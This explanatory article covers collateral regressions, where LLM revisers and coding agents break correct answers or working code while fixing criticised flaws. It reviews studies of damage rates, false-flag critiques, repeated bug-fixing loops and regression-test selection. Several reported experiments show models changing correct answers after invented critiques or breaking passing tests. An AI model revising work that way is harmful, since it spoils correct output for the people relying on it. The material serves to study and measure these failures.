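# Collateral regressions: what breaks when a revision fixes a criticised flaw

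## What a collateral regression is

A collateral regression is something in a piece of work that was right before a revision and is wrong, missing or worse after it. Programmers have long used "regression" for behaviour that worked in one version of a program and fails in the next. "Collateral" adds that the damage was a by-product of changing the work to remove a flaw someone had pointed out. The change may damage a passing test, a true sentence, the author's meaning or the agreed scope of the job. The problem matters more now that large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) criticise and rewrite each other's output automatically, often without anyone reading both versions.

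### The critique-and-revise loop

The process starts with a draft. A critic, human or model, writes a critique stating what is wrong with it, and a reviser changes the draft in response. The flaw the critic identifies is the target flaw. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues call the three steps initial response, feedback and refinement in their survey of this research, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* One model may do all three steps, or different models may share them, and some systems skip the written critique and just ask for a better answer. Researchers then score the result as a fourth step.

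That score is often also used to grade the critique. A critique is free text with no answer key, so grading it directly is hard. One shortcut is to check only the critique's verdict on whether the draft is correct. For *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people read critiques from a benchmark that used this shortcut, and 26% of the critiques had the right verdict but a poor analysis. Their own benchmark has the model apply its critique and then checks whether the new answer is correct. They call this closed-loop evaluation.

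The idea is older than that benchmark. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reported that critiques helped refinement only when the experimenters picked the best of several, and that using similar computing power to pick the best of several fresh answers did about as well. In *The Critique of Critique* (2024), GPT-4 revised the same outputs using better and worse critiques, and the better critiques tended to produce better revisions. *EnGRICH* (2026) still includes a revision test, on the grounds that comparing a critique with a reference does not fully show whether it contains anything a reviser can act on.

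The critique may contribute little to a better final answer. Tang and colleagues warn that a model may ignore the draft and solve the problem afresh, and they added a check against this. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, tested how much the critique contributes on writing tasks. Replacing a small critic with a larger one, while keeping the reviser fixed, produced critiques that looked better on their own but hardly improved the revisions on average. The revisions improved a good deal when a larger reviser worked from the same critique. They therefore grade the critique and revision together, on whether the critique targets a real weakness, whether the reviser follows it, and whether the criticised aspect improves. They also check that both stay faithful to the original instruction, but no part of the grade specifically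 measures what the revision made worse elsewhere.

### A fix that breaks something else

Suppose a program contains this function, which averages a list of scores:

```python
def average(scores):
    return sum(scores) / len(scores)
```

A critic reports that an empty list makes the function divide by zero. The critic is right, and the reviser produces this:

```python
def average(scores):
    if not scores:
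        return None, "no scores"
    return sum(scores) / len(scores), None
```

The function used to return a number. It now returns a pair, the result followed by an error message. A new test passes after checking that the function doesn't crash on an empty list. An older test, which checks that the average of 2 and 4 equals 3.0, now fails because the function returns `(3.0, None)`. Programmers call the older test a pass-to-pass test because it passed before the fix and should still pass. Any other code that does arithmetic with the result will fail too. If the reviser had kept the plain number for non-empty lists, both tests would have passed.

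Checkmk, a program for monitoring computer systems, once had a similar fault. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) describes a refactoring (a change meant to tidy code without altering what it does) that replaced `None` with an empty list where the state of a network link was missing. A later check treated anything other than `None` as real information, so Checkmk reported the link as down instead of falling back on traffic counters. Only one of five tests run on the faulty version exposed the fault. The eventual fix restored `None` and kept the rest of the refactoring. No critique prompted the original change, but the regression arose in the same way, from a new return value that looked harmless where the programmer wrote it and caused a failure elsewhere.

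Revising prose can cause the same problem, but there are no tests to catch it. Imagine a leaflet that reads: "Take one tablet twice a day. Do not drink alcohol during treatment. The daily dose is one tablet." A critic points out that the first and last sentences contradict each other. The reviser replaces the whole text with: "Take one tablet twice a day, in the morning and in the evening, with a glass of water." The new version removes the contradiction and reads more smoothly, but it also drops the warning about alcohol. A reader who checks only for the contradiction will approve it.

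### Other ways a revision can fail

Both invented examples are collateral regressions in the strict sense, because the critique was correct, the reviser removed the target flaw, and something else broke. Two other failures can look the same in a final score but need different remedies.

One is damage from a false flag, a critique that reports a flaw where there is none. If a critic insisted that the average of 2 and 4 is 2 and the reviser accepted this, correct code would become incorrect. A better critic would have prevented this harm, whereas in the strict case the critique needed no improvement and the reviser was at fault. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, found that models do give way like this, sometimes to a bare contradiction. In a diagnostic experiment in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), the experimenters told each of five models whether its first answer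 was correct, without revealing the answer. The models then kept 97% to 99.9% of their correct answers, so much of this damage seems to come from not knowing which answers are already right. But a model can keep a short answer just by repeating it. The experiment doesn't test the harder job of changing one part of a long document while keeping everything that was right.

A revision can also fail by leaving the target flaw in place. This is not a regression, because nothing that was right has been lost. It can happen even when the critique is precise, as Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*. They gave 19 models writing tasks with constraints that a program could check, such as an exact word count, and after each draft the program reported every remaining violation. With up to eight revisions, average success ranged from 17.4% for the weakest model to 99.8%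 for the strongest. Among the failed attempts at an exact length, 84.8% contained a draft that repeated an earlier one byte for byte. Some models barely reacted to the feedback. One had a median length change of zero words across requests that ranged from cutting ten words to adding twenty.

### Four outcomes and two rates

If each output counts as either right or wrong, a revision has four possible outcomes for each one. The last column of the table gives the numbers for an example with 100 outputs, 80 of them correct at the start.

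| Before | After | What the revision did | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | repaired an error | 4 |
| right | wrong | broke a correct output | 4 |
| right | right | left a correct output correct | 76 |
| wrong | wrong | left the output incorrect | 16 |

Two rates summarize the table. The repair rate, *r*, is the share of incorrect outputs that the revision makes correct, here 4 out of 20, or 20%. The damage rate, *d*, is the share of correct outputs that it makes incorrect, here 4 out of 80, or 5%. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) uses the terms "recovery" and "harm", while *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) uses "correction" and "corruption". Earlier, *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) listed the four cases and separated a model's ability to keep right answers from its ability to fix wrong ones.

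Call the starting accuracy *a*. Of the outputs that were correct, a share 1 − *d* stays correct. Of the remaining 1 − *a*, a share *r* becomes correct. Accuracy after one round is therefore

*a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

Subtract *a* and the change in accuracy is (1 − *a*)*r* − *ad*. This is plain bookkeeping and needs no assumption about how the model works. As long as some outputs start out wrong and the revision breaks at least one correct one, revision helps only if

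*r*/*d* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

In the example, *r*/*d* and *a*/(1 − *a*) are both 4, so accuracy stays at 80% even though the reviser is four times as likely to fix a wrong output as to break a right one.

The required ratio rises steeply as the share of correct drafts increases. It is 1 when half of the drafts are correct, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. Reitich points out that at 95%, a damage rate above 1/19 (about 5.3%) means a net loss even if the reviser repairs every error.

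Zhang's measurements show how much the starting point matters. He asked models to reconsider their own answers, with no new evidence. Llama-3.1-8B, on grade-school maths problems, and Llama-3.1-70B, on yes/no reading questions, both had a repair rate of 35.0%. The smaller model broke 19.1% of its correct answers and still gained 25.5 points, because only 17.4% of its answers were correct to begin with. The larger model broke just 5.4% and lost 1.1 points, because it started at about 89%. Anyone who looked only at the change in accuracy would have picked the smaller model as the safer reviser, though it was more than three times as likely to spoil a correct answer. (The tasks differ too, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two models.)

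Accuracy before and after a revision isn't enough to calculate the two rates without a record of what happened to each item. Reitich reworks a published result in which GPT-4 went from 191 correct answers out of 200 to 183 after correcting itself. The model could have lost those eight by breaking eight correct answers and repairing none, or by breaking seventeen and repairing all nine of its errors.

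The rates apply to a particular reviser with particular input on a particular set of tasks. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a worked solution from another model, Mistral, for each of 500 arithmetic problems. Mistral's solutions repaired 32 of Llama's answers and broke 114. When he reversed the roles, Llama's solutions repaired 263 of Mistral's answers and broke 10.

If the rates stayed the same from round to round, accuracy would approach *r*/(*r* + *d*), a limit that *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives for repeated attempts at a single question. In the example, the limit is 80%. Drafts that start at 60% accuracy would rise towards it, while drafts that start at 90% would fall to 87.5% after one round and keep falling towards 80%.

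### Losses that a right-or-wrong score cannot show

The damage rate misses strict collateral regressions because it counts only outputs that were entirely correct before the revision, and these outputs already had a real flaw. The averaging function was wrong before the fix, because it crashed on an empty list, and wrong after it, because it returned a pair. It therefore goes in the wrong-to-wrong row, along with outputs that the reviser never touched. The error is worse for the leaflet, whose revision counts as a repair if the judge looks only for the contradiction.

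Jiang and colleagues' success measure has the same limit. It multiplies the results of all the checks, each scored 1 or 0, so a single failure makes the score 0. In their exact-length tasks, the draft also had to keep certain words. A reviser that reached the right length by deleting one of those words would get the same 0 as one that kept the words but missed the length.

The remedy is to count smaller units, which for code can be individual tests or requirements. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that built a messaging app against a list of 56 requirements. In the third round, the server-side score for "delete chat history" fell from 1 to 0.5 while the agents were fixing other items. A verdict on the whole app would have been "incomplete" both before and after that round. For text, someone can list the facts in the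 draft and check which are still there after the revision, or rate several qualities separately.

Ratings can also show that something got worse without becoming wrong. In *CriticGen* (2026), a model revised answers in response to feedback on one quality at a time, and the evaluation compared the old and new versions on that quality. Revision improved the quality in 73.17% of cases, left it unchanged in 20.11% and made it worse in 6.72%. Finding out whether the other 93% got worse on other qualities would require rating those too.

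## Mistaken critiques that turn correct work into incorrect work

A critic asked to find faults may wrongly report one in a correct draft, and the reviser may then break the draft by acting on the critique. The damage rate *d* includes these losses, but not strict collateral regressions.

If the reviser touches only drafts that the critic has flagged, *d* is the product of three shares:

*d* = (correct drafts that the critic flags) × (flagged correct drafts that the reviser changes) × (changed drafts that end up wrong)

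For a question with a single right answer, the last share is always 1, since any other answer is wrong. For code it can be lower, because many different programs can solve the same task, and a reviser can act on a mistaken critique and still leave a program that works.

Asking a critic to look for faults raises the share of its findings that are mistaken, especially when it has already found the real errors. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) compared a single review with a review in two rounds. The single review found 2.64 real errors per item and raised 5.23 false flags, about twice as many. With a second round, real errors rose only to 3.03, while false flags rose to 8.47. On one item, the critic found three real errors in the first round and added seven findings in the second. Only one of the seven was a real error, and the others included style suggestions, speculative worries about performance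 and hypothetical edge cases. However, a false flag harms the work only if a reviser acts on it, and these figures don't measure how often that happens.

### One reviser and three critics

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) tracks what happened to each solution that a critic rejected. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems once each and got 52 right. A critic then saw each problem and solution, but not the reference answer, and either accepted the solution or rejected it with a written critique. After a rejection, Flash-Lite revised its solution once.

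Three critics reviewed the same 100 solutions: Flash-Lite itself; gpt-oss-20b, a mid-sized model from a different family; and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. All the answers were numbers, so a program could grade them exactly. The table shows what happened to each rejected solution.

| Critic | Rejected | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer | Wrong, answer kept | Right, answer kept | Final accuracy |
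|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite (self-review) | 59 | 9 | 3 | 23 | 9 | 15 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 52% |

Review by gpt-oss-20b raised accuracy by 12 points and broke no correct answers. Self-review caught 41 of the 48 wrong solutions, compared with 27 for gpt-oss-20b, but it also rejected 18 of the 52 correct ones (35%), while gpt-oss-20b rejected one. Self-review raised accuracy by six points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.146). Review by Llama-3.1-8B accepted nearly everything and changed no final answers, but doubled the number of tokens used.

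One of the three broken answers came from a plausible but mistaken critique. Flash-Lite had correctly answered 17 to a question about counting circles. As critic, it objected that the solution wrongly assumed 17 distinct circles for any triangle, and it cited the well-known nine-point circle theorem to argue that the true number must be smaller. As reviser, it then changed 17 to 7.

### Why a low damage rate can mislead

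Self-review broke only 3 of 52 correct answers, a damage rate of 5.8%. The rate was low because the reviser usually kept its answer when the critic was mistaken. The critic wrongly flagged 18 of the 52, and the reviser changed only 3 of those, which made all three wrong, as any change to a correct numerical answer would. Had the reviser changed all 18, the damage rate would have been 35%, and accuracy would have dropped to 43% even with the nine repairs.

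Tanveer calls the reviser's tendency to keep its answer "revision inertia", though the table suggests that this tendency was selective. After self-review, the reviser changed 32 of the 41 wrong answers that the critic rejected (78%) but only 17% of the correct answers that it rejected. Perhaps the reviser worked through each problem again and arrived at the same number wherever it could solve the problem reliably. Whatever the reason, the reviser protected most of the correct answers, and another reviser given the same critiques might not. A damage rate is therefore of little use for judging a critic unless it is reported with the false-flag rate and the share of critiques acted on.

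The study is small, and Tanveer describes it as a pilot. It covers one reviser, one round and one kind of problem, and the difference in final accuracy between self-review and review by gpt-oss-20b is not statistically significant (p = 0.238). Because of a provider's rate limit, the critics saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. The same limit cut off 16% of the reviews by gpt-oss-20b, which Tanveer counted as acceptances, so its measured catch rate and false-flag rate may both be slightly too low. In the title, Tanveer attributes the difference to capability, but gpt-oss-20b also belongs to a different model family from the reviser, and one such critic is too few to separate the two explanations.

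A reviser that ignores critiques also ignores the good ones. Yang (2026) compared two ways of organising a team of models on mathematics problems in *Precise but Uncoupled*. In one, a dedicated reviewer gave its critique as separate advice to the model solving the problem. In the other, the models discussed a shared candidate answer and had to approve it together. The dedicated reviewer's warnings were correct 86.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% in the group discussion, but the discussion produced more repairs because its critiques were more likely to change the answer.

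Newer models also fail to act on critiques. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on repairing failing programs over ten attempts. Among the programs that were never repaired, the model returned the same wrong program every time in about 38% of cases when given only the latest critique, and in about 49% when given the full history of attempts. Every program started out failing, so the experiment did not measure how often revision breaks correct programs.

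Revising a wrong answer in response to a critique often produces another wrong answer. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) examined models that revised answers after debating other models or reviewing their own work. Across 14 combinations of model, test and method, between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong. The paper calls a changed answer a "detection", but the researchers had no record of whether the model had noticed an error, and a change could come from recalculation or chance.

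They also say that under 2% of all changes were to correct answers, so by their account the 53–94% describes failed repairs, not correct answers made wrong. That is hard to reconcile with some of their accuracy figures. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to graduate-level science questions, it made 126 changes over three runs. About a third of the new answers were correct, but accuracy fell by two points. Replacing one wrong answer with another cannot lower accuracy, so either the reviews changed more correct answers than the reported 2%, or the grading program couldn't read many of the answers.

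### Repeated bug-fixing

Coding assistants often repeat critique and revision until they find nothing more to fix. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) studied what this does to programs when nobody checks the changes. The study used 20 programming-contest problems and 40 C++ submissions for each, some correct and some incorrect. A program counted as correct only if it passed every hidden test, with an average of about 23 tests per problem. Two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, served as both critic and reviser. In each round they saw the current program but no record of earlier rounds.

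The experiment used two formats. For a search-and-replace edit, the model named the most important bug and gave the lines to find and their replacements. The prompt told it that the program might have no bugs and how to answer in that case. For a whole-file edit, the model wrote out the entire corrected program with no critique. The rates below are per round, at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token. The last column gives what the long-run accuracy would be if the two rates stayed constant.

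| Model and edit format | Program at the start | Repair rate *r* | Damage rate *d* | *r*/(*r* + *d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, search-and-replace | correct | 6.2% | 29.3% | 17% |
| Gemini, search-and-replace | incorrect | 2.3% | 26.1% | 8% |
| Gemini, whole file | correct | 4.0% | 16.5% | 20% |
| Gemini, whole file | incorrect | 10.1% | 7.3% | 58% |
| Qwen, search-and-replace | correct | 4.1% | 42.4% | 9% |
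| Qwen, search-and-replace | incorrect | 0.4% | 44.0% | 1% |
| Qwen, whole file | correct | 1.6% | 9.9% | 14% |
| Qwen, whole file | incorrect | 1.9% | 6.3% | 23% |

Programs can switch between correct and incorrect from round to round, so both rates can be measured for both starting points. In seven of the eight rows, the models were more likely to break a correct program than to repair an incorrect one. The exception is Gemini rewriting whole files that began incorrect. With some randomness in the models' output (temperature 0.7), search-and-replace edits still broke between 19% and 39% of correct programs per round, while whole-file edits broke under 2%. The two formats differ in more than the size of the edit, so this gap doesn't show whether smaller edits are safer.

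Many false flags did no damage. Sometimes the model reported a bug and then replaced the flagged lines with identical ones. In other cases the edit had no effect because the model gave lines to search for that did not occur in the program. The damage rate therefore understates how often the critic was wrong, as it did with Tanveer's reviser.

Some runs repeated the same edits in a cycle. In one, Gemini changed `l - k + 1` to `l - k` in a calculation of a word's length, then changed it back in the next round. It gave a confident reason each time, but in the example as printed, each reason supports the opposite edit. Because the model had no memory of earlier rounds, it would repeat the two edits forever. Search-and-replace edits produced more and longer cycles than whole-file edits did. Some cycles alternated between a correct and an incorrect program, so whether the final version worked depended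 on when the loop stopped.

Wang-Lin and colleagues also looked for the source of the false flags in Qwen's internal activations. They took the difference between its average activations on programs it confidently judged buggy and on programs it confidently judged clean. Subtracting some of this difference while the model worked stopped all edits, which kept every correct program correct but left every incorrect one unrepaired. When they added enough of it instead, the model described a five-line "Hello, World!" program as correct and, in the same sentence, as containing a bug. The method can make Qwen flag more or fewer programs, but it doesn't make the flags more accurate.

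The most important limitation is that the prompts contained the program but not the problem it was meant to solve. The models had to guess a program's purpose from its code, and a working program that handles an unusual contest rule can easily look wrong to a reader who doesn't know the rule. The rates are for small models without a problem statement, and they may be much worse than those of a coding assistant with a clear specification and tests to run.

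### Where repeated revision would lead

The limit *r*/(*r* + *d*) from the previous section depends on both rates staying the same in every round, an assumption that *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* makes for whole datasets as well as single questions. To derive the limit, write *a*ₙ for the accuracy after *n* rounds. The one-round formula then rearranges to

*a*ₙ₊₁ = *r* + (1 − *r* − *d*)*a*ₙ

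Accuracy stops changing at the value *a*\* for which *a*\* = *r* + (1 − *r* − *d*)*a*\*, and solving this gives

*a*\* = *r*/(*r* + *d*)

At that point each round breaks exactly as many answers as it repairs. Subtracting *a*\* from both sides of the first equation shows how accuracy gets there:

*a*ₙ − *a*\* = (1 − *r* − *d*)ⁿ(*a*₀ − *a*\*)

The distance from the limit shrinks by the same factor in every round, as long as *r* + *d* is above 0 and below 2.

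In the first row of the table, *r* is 6.2% and *d* is 29.3%, so the limit is 0.062/0.355, or about 17%. Each round leaves 64.5% of the remaining distance to that limit, so a set of programs that were all correct at the start would fall to 71% correct after one round, about 27% after five, and eventually about 17%.

If the rates were constant, as assumed, the second row would match the first, because it describes the same model and the same kind of edit applied to programs that began incorrect. The damage rates agree within their margins of error, but the repair rates are 6.2% and 2.3%, with standard errors of only 0.5 and 0.2 points. The discrepancy is larger still for Gemini's whole-file edits, where the implied limits on accuracy are 20% and 58%, although constant rates would give a single limit.

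The likely reason is that programs differ in ways that "correct" and "incorrect" do not capture. A program the model has just broken may work again once a single edit is undone, whereas a contestant's failed attempt may need a new approach, which would explain the higher repair rate in the first row. In the whole-file runs, a program that became correct through the model's own rewriting is probably already in the form the model tends to produce. That leaves less to change, which would explain the lower damage rate in those runs. Also, once the model finds no bug in a program at temperature 0, it will give the same verdict every time, so both rates for that program drop to zero. The 17% therefore shows where such rates would lead if they persisted, but it is a poor forecast of how these programs ended up.

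### Critics that run the code and critics that only read it

Other tests on code give the model the task as well as the program. In Self-Refine, a model writes, criticises and revises its own answer without outside feedback. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested this method on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Self-Refine did not reliably raise the share of problems solved at the first attempt and often lowered it, because critics invented flaws in working code and the reviser added bugs in response. Smaller critics made the problem worse. They also increased the total compute they were supposed to reduce, because they kept the loop going for longer. In Tanveer's experiment, the smallest critic was harmless because it accepted almost everything. A small critic's effect seems to depend on whether it errs towards approving or objecting, which can change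 with the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B mostly returned empty text under an earlier version of Tanveer's prompt.

*Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, compared Self-Refine with Self-Debug, in which the model sees what happened when its program ran. It tested seven models on three sets of Python problems, with both methods starting from the same first draft. Self-Refine lowered accuracy in 16 of the 21 combinations of model and problem set, by as much as 8.07 percentage points, and raised it in four. Self-Debug raised accuracy in 16, by up to 9.57 points, and left it unchanged in the other five.

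Self-Debug rarely broke a correct program, whereas Self-Refine often broke more programs than it repaired. Both started from the same drafts, so a better starting point can't explain the difference. A correct program produces no failure when it is run, which gives the reviser less reason to change it. Execution feedback can still mislead if the tests are wrong, and most prose has no comparable tests to run.

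### Planting errors in critiques

In all these experiments, the critics' mistakes arose naturally. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, introduced mistakes deliberately. They started with a large set of machine-written video captions, each paired with a human expert's critique and a revised caption. They then had language models degrade the critiques in one way at a time. To make a critique inaccurate, the model added an invented point or replaced a true detail with a false one. For example, a critique that corrected the colour of a man's clothes from white to black was altered to correct it to blue. Other versions left out a needed correction, or identified a fault without giving the fix.

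They then trained a copy of one video model on each version of the critiques. In one test, each model had to choose whether the original or the revised caption matched the video better. The model trained on the intact critiques chose the revised caption 89.8% of the time. The figure was 67.2% for critiques without the fix, 56.6% for critiques with a correction missing, and 47.1% for inaccurate critiques, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Training on the inaccurate critiques also did the most harm to the captions and critiques the models wrote.

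The experiment shows that false statements in critiques can do more harm than omissions, at least as training material. It doesn't show how many captions the false critiques would have spoiled, because Cen and colleagues measured the trained models and not the individual revisions. A direct test would give revisers correct drafts with deliberately false criticisms and count how many drafts stay correct. The contradictions in Tang and Lin's experiment, described in the previous section, come closer to such a test.

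### Results with stronger models

Most of the models above are small or old, and a better model might raise fewer false flags. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer ones on their ability to revise their own answers without outside help. Their figures for the four outcomes give these damage rates:

| Model | Logic formulas (SAT) | Reasoning, open answers (BBEH) | Reasoning, multiple choice (BBEH) | Expert questions (HLE) |
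|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 6% | 24% | 35% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 24% | 38% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1% | 7% | 8% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1% | 25% | 23% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 0% | 0.5% | 3% | 27% |

"Gemini Pro" is Gemini 3 Pro Preview in the first three columns and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro in the last. The strongest model breaks fewer answers, but the task matters at least as much. The rate for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which Tanveer used as reviser, ranges from under 1% to 52% across tasks. In the logic task, the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, and it can check a candidate answer step by step, which may be why it leaves correct answers alone. But the prompts also differed. Models wrote a separate critique for the reasoning and expert questions but not for the logic formulas, so they were pushed less to find fault in the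 task where they broke the fewest answers.

Some of these losses may not come from false flags. Claude Haiku 4.5 initially answered 11% of the expert questions correctly, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses that a second attempt would lose regardless of the critique. Its accuracy still rose to 13.5% because there were so many wrong answers to repair. Needless revision is clearer in a word-clue game, where the same model replaced its clue in about 99% of turns after reviewing it, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889.

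A checking step meant to improve a strong system can also do it heavy damage. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) describes a system built on Grok 4.6 that correctly answered 450 of 470 questions from stored records in its first pass. To fix the remaining errors, the developers tried a verifier that had to either cite evidence for an answer or revise it. It corrected 3 of the 12 wrong answers it had a chance of fixing.

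The developers then ran the verifier on a control set of 60 answers, 58 of them correct. It revised 19 of the correct answers and made 11 of them wrong, a damage rate of 19% (11 of 58). If the control set was typical, the verifier would have broken about 85 of the 450 correct answers, when there were only 20 wrong ones to repair. The developers rejected the verifier under an acceptance rule they had set before the test.

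## Code fixes that break behaviour that worked

Most software projects have a suite of automated tests, each checking one piece of behaviour. Running the suite before and after a change shows which tests stopped passing, which an overall judgement of the program can miss.

Researchers have used such suites mainly to study coding agents, which are LLMs that can search a project, edit its files and run commands on their own. The agents in these studies start from bug reports, feature requests or specifications instead of critiques. A bug report is close to a critique because it describes what is wrong with the program. A feature request doesn't identify a flaw, but the agent still has to change one part of the program without breaking the rest.

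### How a local fix reaches distant code

Code that calls a function relies on what the function accepts and returns. *Beyond Accuracy* (Nashid, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a changed signature, the line that sets a function's name and inputs. Every call to the function has to change with it. If the agent misses one, the Java compiler usually rejects the program, but Python normally raises an error only when the program reaches the outdated call, which may be in a rarely used feature.

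A fix can also leave the signature alone and change what the result means, as when an empty list replaced `None` in Checkmk.

A mistake in shared code can affect everything that uses it. In *TensorBench*, Yan and Kjolstad (2026) had agents extend Scorch, a numerical computing library with its own compiler. Many of Scorch's operations pass through the same compilation steps, so a small error in one step can corrupt operations that the agent never looked at.

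Sometimes a fix breaks working behaviour because the reviser doesn't know the behaviour was required. A programmer who added a special case last year may remember the customer who needed it, but an agent in a new conversation sees only the code, where an unexplained special case can look like clutter. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave agents a series of requests on the same project, each in a fresh conversation. When an agent's work on a later request broke something, it was usually behaviour that the same agent had built for an earlier one.

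### Scoring a patch with two sets of tests

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, has a scoring method that can detect such damage. It contains 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, each built around an issue that the project's developers have already fixed. A patch is a set of changes to a program's files, and the scoring works like this:

1. Take the project as it was just before the developers' fix.
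2. Run the tests on that version, apply the developers' patch, and run them again. Tests that went from failing to passing become the fail-to-pass set. Tests that passed both times become the pass-to-pass set.
3. Give the agent the issue report and the old version of the project, and collect its patch.
4. Apply the patch to a clean copy and run both sets. The issue counts as resolved only if every test in both sets passes.

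The averaging function from the first section, which crashed on an empty list, shows why both sets of tests are necessary. Suppose the only fail-to-pass test checks that an empty list no longer crashes it, and the only pass-to-pass test checks that the average of 2 and 4 is 3.0.

| Change to the function | Fail-to-pass test | Pass-to-pass test |
|---|---|---|
| None | fails | passes |
| Returns a pair (result, error message) | passes | fails |
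| Returns `None` for an empty list | passes | passes |
| Returns `None` for fewer than two scores | passes | passes |

It takes both tests to reject both rows. The fail-to-pass test alone would accept the second row, where the crash is gone but every caller breaks, and the pass-to-pass test alone would accept the first, where the agent did nothing.

They also accept the last row, which is a regression. For a single score of 5, the function used to return 5.0 and now returns `None`. The crash is gone and the old test still passes, but neither test covers a list with one score.

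The combined verdict also marks both of the first two rows as unresolved. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) point out that SWE-bench already runs the pass-to-pass tests but its public rankings don't show how many of them each agent breaks. They counted these failures themselves.

### Telling an agent which tests a change could affect

An agent could catch many regressions by running the tests before it submits a patch. But a large project's full test suite may take too long to run, and the tests next to the edited file miss code that depends on it indirectly. Human programmers have long had this problem too, and by 2004 a tool called Chianti could analyse which parts of a Java program a change affected.

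In *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) traced the actions of five agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks checked by human developers, and found that the agents often chose the wrong regression tests. The agents often failed to write a test that reproduced the reported bug, and most relied on simple command-line scripts instead of debuggers or program analysis tools. They ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old, so newer agents may choose tests better.

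TDAD, the tool that Alonso and colleagues built, makes the choice for the agent. It reads a Python project without running it and records which functions call each other, which files import each other and which tests exercise which code. For a given change, it then scores each test by how closely the test is linked to the changed code:

score = 0.7 × *w* + 0.3 × *c*

Here *w* is a weight for the type of link and *c* is the confidence that the link is real. A test that exercises the changed code directly has *w* = 0.95 and *c* = 1, for a score of 0.965. A test that reaches the code through a chain of up to three calls has *w* = 0.70 and *c* = 0.56, for a score of 0.658. A test that only imports the changed file scores 0.485. Alonso and colleagues first set these numbers by judgement and later had an AI agent refine them. The agent that fixes the bug receives a text file that maps source files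 to tests, along with 20 lines of instructions to make the fix, look up the related tests, run them and repair any failures.

One experiment compared three versions of an agent on the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model running on consumer hardware. The first version had no extra help, the second had general instructions for test-driven development (writing a test before the code that should pass it), and the third had those instructions and a map of affected tests.

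| | No extra help | Told to write tests first | Given the map of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches produced | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Pass-to-pass tests run | 9,245 | 8,040 | 8,536 |
| Pass-to-pass tests broken | 562 | 799 | 155 |
| Share of tests broken | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 26 (30%) | 25 (33%) | 25 (34%) |
| Patches that broke every test | 3 | 5 | 1 |

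With the map, the number of broken tests fell from 562 to 155, but the agent resolved two fewer issues. The general instruction to write tests first instead raised the number of broken tests to 799. Alonso and colleagues suggest that the long instructions crowded out code the small model needed to see, and that agents told to work this way attempted bigger changes across more files. They did not test either explanation directly against the number of broken tests, and they expect that larger models might not have the problem.

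They also suggest that agents with the map produced fewer patches because they held back when it showed a high risk. But agents without the map that were told only to write tests first produced almost as few. The longer procedure may instead have left more runs without a finished patch within the 15-minute limit.

The researchers report that no patch in any of the three groups both resolved its issue and broke a test. If they used SWE-bench's standard verdict, this count had to be zero, because that verdict treats an issue as resolved only if the pass-to-pass tests also pass. If they judged resolution separately from those tests, the result means that none of the damage was a collateral regression in the strict sense, because the target flaw was still there whenever something else broke.

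### Why test-level and patch-level rates can disagree

The share of broken tests fell by 70%, yet the share of patches that broke something rose slightly. This can happen when more patches break something but each breaks fewer tests. Suppose there are ten patches, each checked by 100 tests. If one patch breaks all of its tests and the others break none, both rates are 10%. If five patches break one test each, the test-level rate is 0.5% and the patch-level rate is 50%.

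The test-level rate measures how much broke, which a count of patches does not, but a single mistake can dominate the result. In the TDAD experiment, the unaided agent broke all 322 pass-to-pass tests on one issue in Astropy, an astronomy library, while the agent with the map broke 12. On another Astropy issue, the unaided agent broke all 80 tests and the agent with the map submitted no patch. These two issues account for 390 of the 407 fewer tests broken with the map. Without them, the rates are nearly equal, at 1.81% for the unaided agent and 1.74% with the map.

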